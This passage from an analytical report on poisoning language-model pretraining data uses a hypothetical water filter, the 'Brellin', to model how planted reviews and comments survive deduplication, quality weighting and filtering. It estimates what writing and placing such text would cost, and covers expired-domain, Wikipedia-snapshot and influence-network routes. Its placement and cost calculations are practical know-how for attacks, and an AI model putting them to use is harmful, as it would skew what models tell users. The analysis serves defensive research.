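| Semantic | One left | One or a few left | Perhaps only a few left |

Semantic deduplication is the only one of these methods that could greatly reduce a campaign of varied reviews, but Dolma 3 doesn't use it. It would also thin out 250 honest reviews that agree, just as it would 250 invented ones.

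The number of copies left after deduplication also depends on which documents a developer compares. Dolma 3 removes exact copies across all its crawls, while FineWeb's developers compared documents only within each crawl. A page about the Brellin that Common Crawl archived in ten crawls could therefore appear ten times in FineWeb, but only once in Dolma 3 before any weighting. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) explains the developers' choice. When they tried comparing all 96 crawls together, the text that remained from an old crawl contained more advertisements and lists of keywords than the text they had removed. Useful pages tend to stay online and appear in many crawls, so comparing all the crawls had stripped these pages from the older ones.

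### When copying increases the dose

Because people often copy text they find useful, some developers treat the number of copies as a sign of quality. They keep one copy but record how many there were, then train on that copy several times. *FineWeb2* (2025) calls this rehydration and reports that it helped even in languages where deduplication alone had brought little or no improvement.

*K2-V2* (2025), the report on another open model, gives the exact weights. Its developers repeated a web page three times if it had two to five duplicates, and ten times if it had more than 1,000. Here is what could happen to a page about the Brellin that exists in 250 identical copies.

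| Treatment | Times the model trains on the text |
|---|---|
| No deduplication | 250 |
| Dolma 3 | 0 to 7, depending on the quality score |
| K2-V2 | 8 |

In K2-V2, the copies would count for more than a single original page but still far less than 250 separate documents. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a collection of European Portuguese web pages, also gives more weight to pages with more copies, but caps the weight of very large groups because they are likely to be spam or standard filler text. The cap limits the effect of mass copying, though it may also reduce the weight of a news story that hundreds of newspapers have reprinted.

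### Pages that count more than once

Dolma 3 bases its weights on quality scores. Within each of 24 topics, its developers ranked the pages by score and set the number of repetitions with the curve

f(x) = C × (x − 0.4)^p × e^(λ(x − 0.4)).

Here x is a page's position in the ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and f(x) is the average number of times the model trains on it. The model does not train on pages below 0.4. The developers chose C, p and λ for each topic to produce the amount of text they wanted, and capped the average for any quality tier at seven. For a page just above the cut-off, f(x) may be well below one, so the page has only a small chance of being used.

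In tests with 1-billion-parameter models, this curve gave better results than keeping a fixed top share of the pages and repeating them equally. Reflection used a similar but flatter curve for Beam, keeping the top 45% of its filtered English web text and repeating the best pages about twice.

Suppose a respected website publishes a 1,000-token buying guide that praises the Brellin, and the guide gets the maximum weight of seven, so the model trains on 7,000 tokens of it. Suppose someone also places 250 comments of 50 tokens each on other people's pages, for a total of 12,500 tokens. About 4% of the comments would survive extraction and curation, based on the HalfLife figures, leaving ten comments or 500 tokens. The guide would then supply 14 times as much training text as the comments, even though it was much shorter when published.

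Developers also weight whole sources. The table compares the text available for Dolma 3 with the amount in the final mix, as reported in *Olmo 3*. The last column is calculated from those figures.

| Source | Tokens available | Tokens in the mix | Average times used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 0.55 |
| Scientific PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 0.83 |
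| Computer code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 4.5 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.68 |

In this mix, the model trained on less than one full copy of Wikipedia, despite its reputation as a favoured source. Wikipedia can get extra weight later, because many developers follow the main stage of pretraining with brief training on a smaller selection of better text. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that one such selection, of 300 billion tokens, included its Wikipedia data four times. The selection for Olmo 3 had 100 billion tokens, of which 3% were questions and answers generated from Wikipedia and 5.9% were generated from Reddit. A claim in a Reddit post could therefore appear again near the end of training as the answer to a question.

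A page used at this stage is diluted much less, making up 59 times as large a share of the stage's 100 billion tokens as it would of the main stage's 5.93 trillion. The learning rate often keeps falling late in training, but for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 it rose from 0.00003 at the end of the main stage to about 0.0002 at the start of this one, then fell to zero. However, a page in the pool of high-quality web text had less than a 2% chance of being chosen for this stage, because only 22.4 billion of the pool's 1.32 trillion tokens were selected.

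All these weights set how often a model trains on a text, and developers choose them for their effect on test scores. They do not measure how much more a model's answer about the Brellin would change after seven repetitions than after one.

### Defences and their costs

Graf and colleagues propose several defences against planted comments, but they did not test any of them or measure what they would cost.

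Developers could remove all comments from web pages, or filter them more strictly than the main text. This would address the weakness HalfLife exposes, that a planted comment can pass the filters because it appears on the same page as a good article. It would also remove honest comments. A famous product would still have professional reviews, but much of what owners know about the Brellin may exist only in comments below a repair guide.

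Another option is to give less weight to pages that let anyone post without an account. Graf and colleagues describe such pages as a significant fraction of the web, but their counts suggest they make up less than 1% of crawled pages, so losing some would hardly affect the size of a corpus. But most are probably blogs, since WordPress runs on 85% of the pages with comment sections, and small blogs may be among the few places that cover an obscure product. Weighting pages by whether they have open comment forms also does nothing about people who publish on their own websites.

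Comparing crawls over time could reveal text that visitors have added to an old page. It would also flag every active discussion, so a developer would need another way to separate new spam from new information. A newly launched product has no earlier pages to compare. Dolma 3's rule for near-duplicates may even work against this defence, because it keeps the newer version, and a long article with a short comment added is probably a near-duplicate of the original. Keeping the older version would avoid the comment but bring back errors the site had since corrected.

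Website owners could require accounts, limit how often people post and moderate more closely. Changing WordPress's default settings could affect a large share of comment sections at once. Owners would have to do this work, although language model developers would get much of the benefit.

Stricter filters could also remove genuine text on subjects that have little of it. The best evidence is in *Beam Model Technical Report*. Reflection applied a standard set of rules for cleaning web text to the technical pages it had chosen to keep, and found that the rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens on mathematics, science and code. To avoid this, it sorted pages by subject before filtering and wrote separate rules for each subject. Those subjects have enough text to train a classifier, but a single water filter does not, so its specification sheets and parts lists would have to pass rules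 written for ordinary prose.

Filtering changes the amount of competing evidence as well as the amount of planted text. Suppose there are 250 planted reviews of the Brellin and 20 genuine pages that contradict them.

| What the filter removes | Planted pages left | Genuine pages left | Planted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 250 | 20 | 93% |
| Half of the planted pages and 85% of the genuine ones | 125 | 3 | 98% |
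| 90% of the planted pages and no genuine ones | 25 | 20 | 56% |

The removal rates are invented. The filter in the second row halves the number of planted pages, which should help if the model's answer depends on how many there are, but makes the problem worse if it depends on their share of the text on the topic. Even the very accurate filter in the last row leaves the planted pages in the majority, because there were so few genuine pages to begin with.

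## What it costs to write and place enough text

Someone who wants 250 pages about the Brellin in a training corpus has to write them, publish them where a crawler visits, and write and publish extra pages to replace those the filters remove. Language models have made the writing very cheap. The cost of placing the pages and getting them past the filters is harder to estimate and depends a great deal on who is publishing.

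### Writing the text

In late September 2026, OpenAI charged between $0.50 and $50 per million output tokens for its flagship GPT-6 models, at the standard rate for shorter prompts. The table applies these list prices to three amounts of text, from the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to everything that Zhang and colleagues planted in a typical run.

| Amount of finished text | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
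|---|---|---|---|
| 420,000 tokens | $0.21 | $4.20 | $21 |
| 1 million tokens | $0.50 | $10 | $50 |
| 100 million tokens | $50 | $1,000 | $5,000 |

Customers who can wait for their results pay half. Prompts cost extra, as does any reasoning that the model writes before the text itself.

In *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, Tangermann quotes Alber and colleagues as saying that 2,000 false vaccine articles for their medical experiment, or a million tokens, cost $5 to generate. TechSpot quotes a second estimate, that a similar attack on Llama 2, which was trained on two trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles costing under $100. Both estimates come to about a quarter of a cent per article. The first estimate's rate of $5 per million tokens is ten times what GPT-6 Luna now costs, and it matches the rate OpenAI lists for GPT-6.1 Terra, a more capable model.

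Prices have fallen quickly. According to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest model by roughly 80% in July, to $1.20 per million output tokens, and its successor costs less than half that. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* listed a competing model at $0.66 or $1.32 in early September, depending on the time of day.

The second estimate from Alber and colleagues assumes that the effect of planted text depends on its share of the whole corpus. They multiplied the number of articles by 20 because Llama 2's corpus was 20 times as large as theirs. If the effect depends instead on a fixed number of articles, 2,000 would still be enough. The writing is cheap either way. For the later OLMo models, 0.001% of the 7.4 trillion training tokens would be 74 million tokens, which GPT-6 Luna could write for $37. That is about 148,000 articles of 500 tokens each, and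 Tangermann reports that the medical researchers generated 150,000 in a day.

### Placing it where it will survive

The number of planted pages that reach the corpus is

included pages = attempts × inclusion probability.

The number of attempts needed is the number of pages wanted divided by the probability that each attempt succeeds. Graf and colleagues estimated that probability at 0.13% for comments, so getting 250 pages included takes about 190,000 attempts. They suggest a range of 100,000 to a million.

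That calculation counts every crawled page as an attempt, although about 97% of the pages showed no comments. If we count only pages with comment sections, about 4% of comments would survive extraction and filtering, which means someone would need to post far fewer comments. The odds are different for people who publish on their own sites.

| Where the text goes | Chance of inclusion | Attempts for 250 included pages |
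|---|---|---|
| Any crawled page, with or without comments | 0.13% | 190,000 |
| A comment on a page that has them | 4% | 6,300 |
| A new page that does as well as the average crawled page | 9% | 2,800 |
| A page on a site whose pages usually pass (invented rate) | 50% | 500 |

The 9% is the rough survival rate calculated earlier from Dolma 3's figures. The last two rows assume that a crawler has found the pages, which is far from certain for a new site. An established publisher with high-scoring pages may need even fewer, since Dolma 3 repeats pages up to seven times, and 36 pages repeated seven times each would give a model about 250 copies to train on.

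The comment rows make placement look too easy because comments are so short. Matching the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents would take 8,400 comments in the training data, which means posting about 210,000. No experiment has established whether the number of documents or the number of tokens matters more, so the estimate for comments is uncertain by a factor of more than 30, even before accounting for moderation.

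Placing text probably costs much more than writing it. A 50-token comment costs 1/400 of a cent to generate with GPT-6 Luna. If placing each comment cost one cent (an invented figure), placement would cost 400 times as much as writing, and placing 210,000 comments would cost $2,100. A publisher who already owns a well-read site pays almost nothing to add another page, so the people best able to change a model's answers may be those who already supply much of its training text.

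### Two older routes

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) estimated the cost of a different kind of placement, in which someone buys expired domains that image datasets link to. These datasets contain web addresses and captions, so anyone who uses one has to download the images afresh, and a domain's new owner can change what they get. In July 2023, a buyer could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset studied for under $60 a year. In LAION-400M, which lists about 408 million images, that is about 41,000.

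The researchers bought a few lapsed domains to count downloads, but returned an error message instead of images. They tested the effect privately by training a model on a copy of LAION-400M with 1,000 altered images, or 0.00025% of the total. The model then misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time. They also looked for signs that someone had already attacked two of the datasets this way and found none.

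The $60 figure is often a poor guide to the cost of placing text. Common Crawl distributes archived copies of pages, so someone who buys a domain later can't change what the archive already holds. For images, part of the weakness has since been fixed. Six datasets now publish a hash for each image, a short code that changes if the file does, and the most popular download tool can check images against it. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper came without hashes. The check also rejects images that website owners have resized or re-encoded, which they often do. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million were unchanged.

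The second route was through Wikipedia. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia, and a snapshot keeps any false edits that editors had not yet undone. Carlini and colleagues estimated that, because the snapshots followed a predictable schedule, malicious edits could have reached 6.5% of English articles. In the other languages they studied, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. They made no edits and did not estimate the cost, and they expected bans and editing limits to keep any attacker well below these rates.

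The paper proposes that Wikipedia randomise the order of its snapshots, or hold each one back while editors review recent changes. By its estimate, editors undo about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so waiting a day would keep most of them out of the snapshot. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the vulnerability, but the paper reports no change to the snapshots.

Neither estimate is much use for the Brellin. Few Wikipedia articles relate to kitchen water filters, so even someone with a high success rate could not place 250 pages about one there. A single false article would matter only if there were hardly any other text on the subject.

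### What publishers already produce

Influence networks already publish far more text than these calculations require. The American Sunlight Project estimated that the Pravda network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, or almost 10,000 a day. At that pace, the network could publish 2,800 pages in about seven hours, enough for 250 to survive at the average rate.

The number of articles published is a poor measure of how many reach a model's training data, though. Common Crawl had archived very little of the network's English-language site by late 2024, but the amount archived grew about a thousandfold over the next year. A publisher can therefore go quickly from barely present in the archive to well represented. The network's articles also cover many subjects, so far fewer of them address any one claim.

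Other people may place the text for free, as websites did when they copied Chinese state-coordinated news. A company whose press release is widely reprinted gets the same benefit, although deduplication may reduce that benefit. There appear to be no counts for commercial marketing like those for the Pravda network, so the exposure of ordinary products is harder to judge than that of political subjects.

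### What the price leaves out

All the inclusion rates above come from open pipelines. Graf and colleagues used Common Crawl as a stand-in for large developers' crawls. Those developers may visit different pages, revisit them more or less often, and filter them differently. If a developer strips out comments, each comment would have almost no chance of being included, no matter how many someone posted.

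Pages also tend to survive or fail together, because filters block whole sites and reject particular kinds of text. A campaign that uses one site or one template could lose everything at once. If each of 6,300 comments instead had an independent 4% chance of being included, the number included would nearly always fall between 200 and 300.

The publisher then has to wait for the release of a model trained on the text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a knowledge cut-off of 30 April 2026 for a model that OpenAI began releasing on 3 September, about four months later. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna* gives a cut-off of 16 February for a model that was on sale by July. Text published just after a cut-off can only be included in a later model, which the developer may build by updating an old model instead of pretraining again.

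Before the model is released, nobody outside the developer can check whether the text reached the corpus or had any effect. Even after release, a favourable answer about the Brellin might come from genuine reviews or a guess rather than the placed text.

The planted text may also have no lasting effect. In the company experiment, Graf and colleagues tried versions of their text with and without labels such as "User" and "Assistant". Text without labels, which looks most like an ordinary comment, raised the largest model's preference by 18.2 points before instruction tuning. After tuning, the preference was 0.3 points below the clean baseline. The test used 52 million tokens of planted text, or about a million comments of average length. If 4% of posted comments survived, someone would have had to post 26 million of them to plant that much text.

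### A data void and a famous product

The cost depends far more on which view is right than on the price of a token. Suppose the corpus contains 20 pages that oppose a claim about the Brellin and 100,000 that oppose the same claim about a famous filter. On the fixed-number view, we can borrow the figure of 250 documents from the backdoor experiments for both. On the share view, frequency matching gives

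n = m × p / (1 − p),

where m is the number of opposing pages, p is the probability the planted answer should reach, and n is the number of planted pages needed. For an even split, p is 0.5 and n equals m.

The table assumes pages of 1,680 tokens, a 9% chance of inclusion and text from GPT-6 Luna.

| View and subject | Included pages needed | Pages to publish | Cost of writing |
|---|---|---|---|
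| Fixed number, Brellin | 250 | 2,800 | $2.30 |
| Fixed number, famous filter | 250 | 2,800 | $2.30 |
| Share of text, Brellin | 20 | 220 | $0.19 |
| Share of text, famous filter | 100,000 | 1.1 million | $930 |

For the famous filter, the share view requires 400 times as many pages as the fixed-number view. For the Brellin, it requires about a twelfth as many, but this probably overstates the difference because a model may not learn a claim from 20 pages at all. Liu and colleagues' best cut-off between recalled and forgotten English facts was 108 documents. If the Brellin needed about that many, the two views would differ by little more than a factor of two. Both views therefore give similar estimates of the risk to an obscure product, and those estimates are worrying if the planted answer survives post-training.

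A large organisation could write and publish enough text about the famous filter, even by the higher estimate. The writing would cost less than $1,000, and publishing 1.1 million pages would take less than four months at the Pravda network's rate. A small company could also afford the text, but it would struggle to get so many pages about one water filter crawled, and a campaign of that size would be hard to hide.

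Peng and colleagues found that obscure topics needed about 40% fewer planted samples, which implies a much smaller gap. If a famous filter needed 250 planted documents, the Brellin would need 150. That result comes from fine-tuning, but if it also held for pretraining, the 100 extra documents needed because of the famous filter's 100,000 genuine pages would cost less than a dollar to write.
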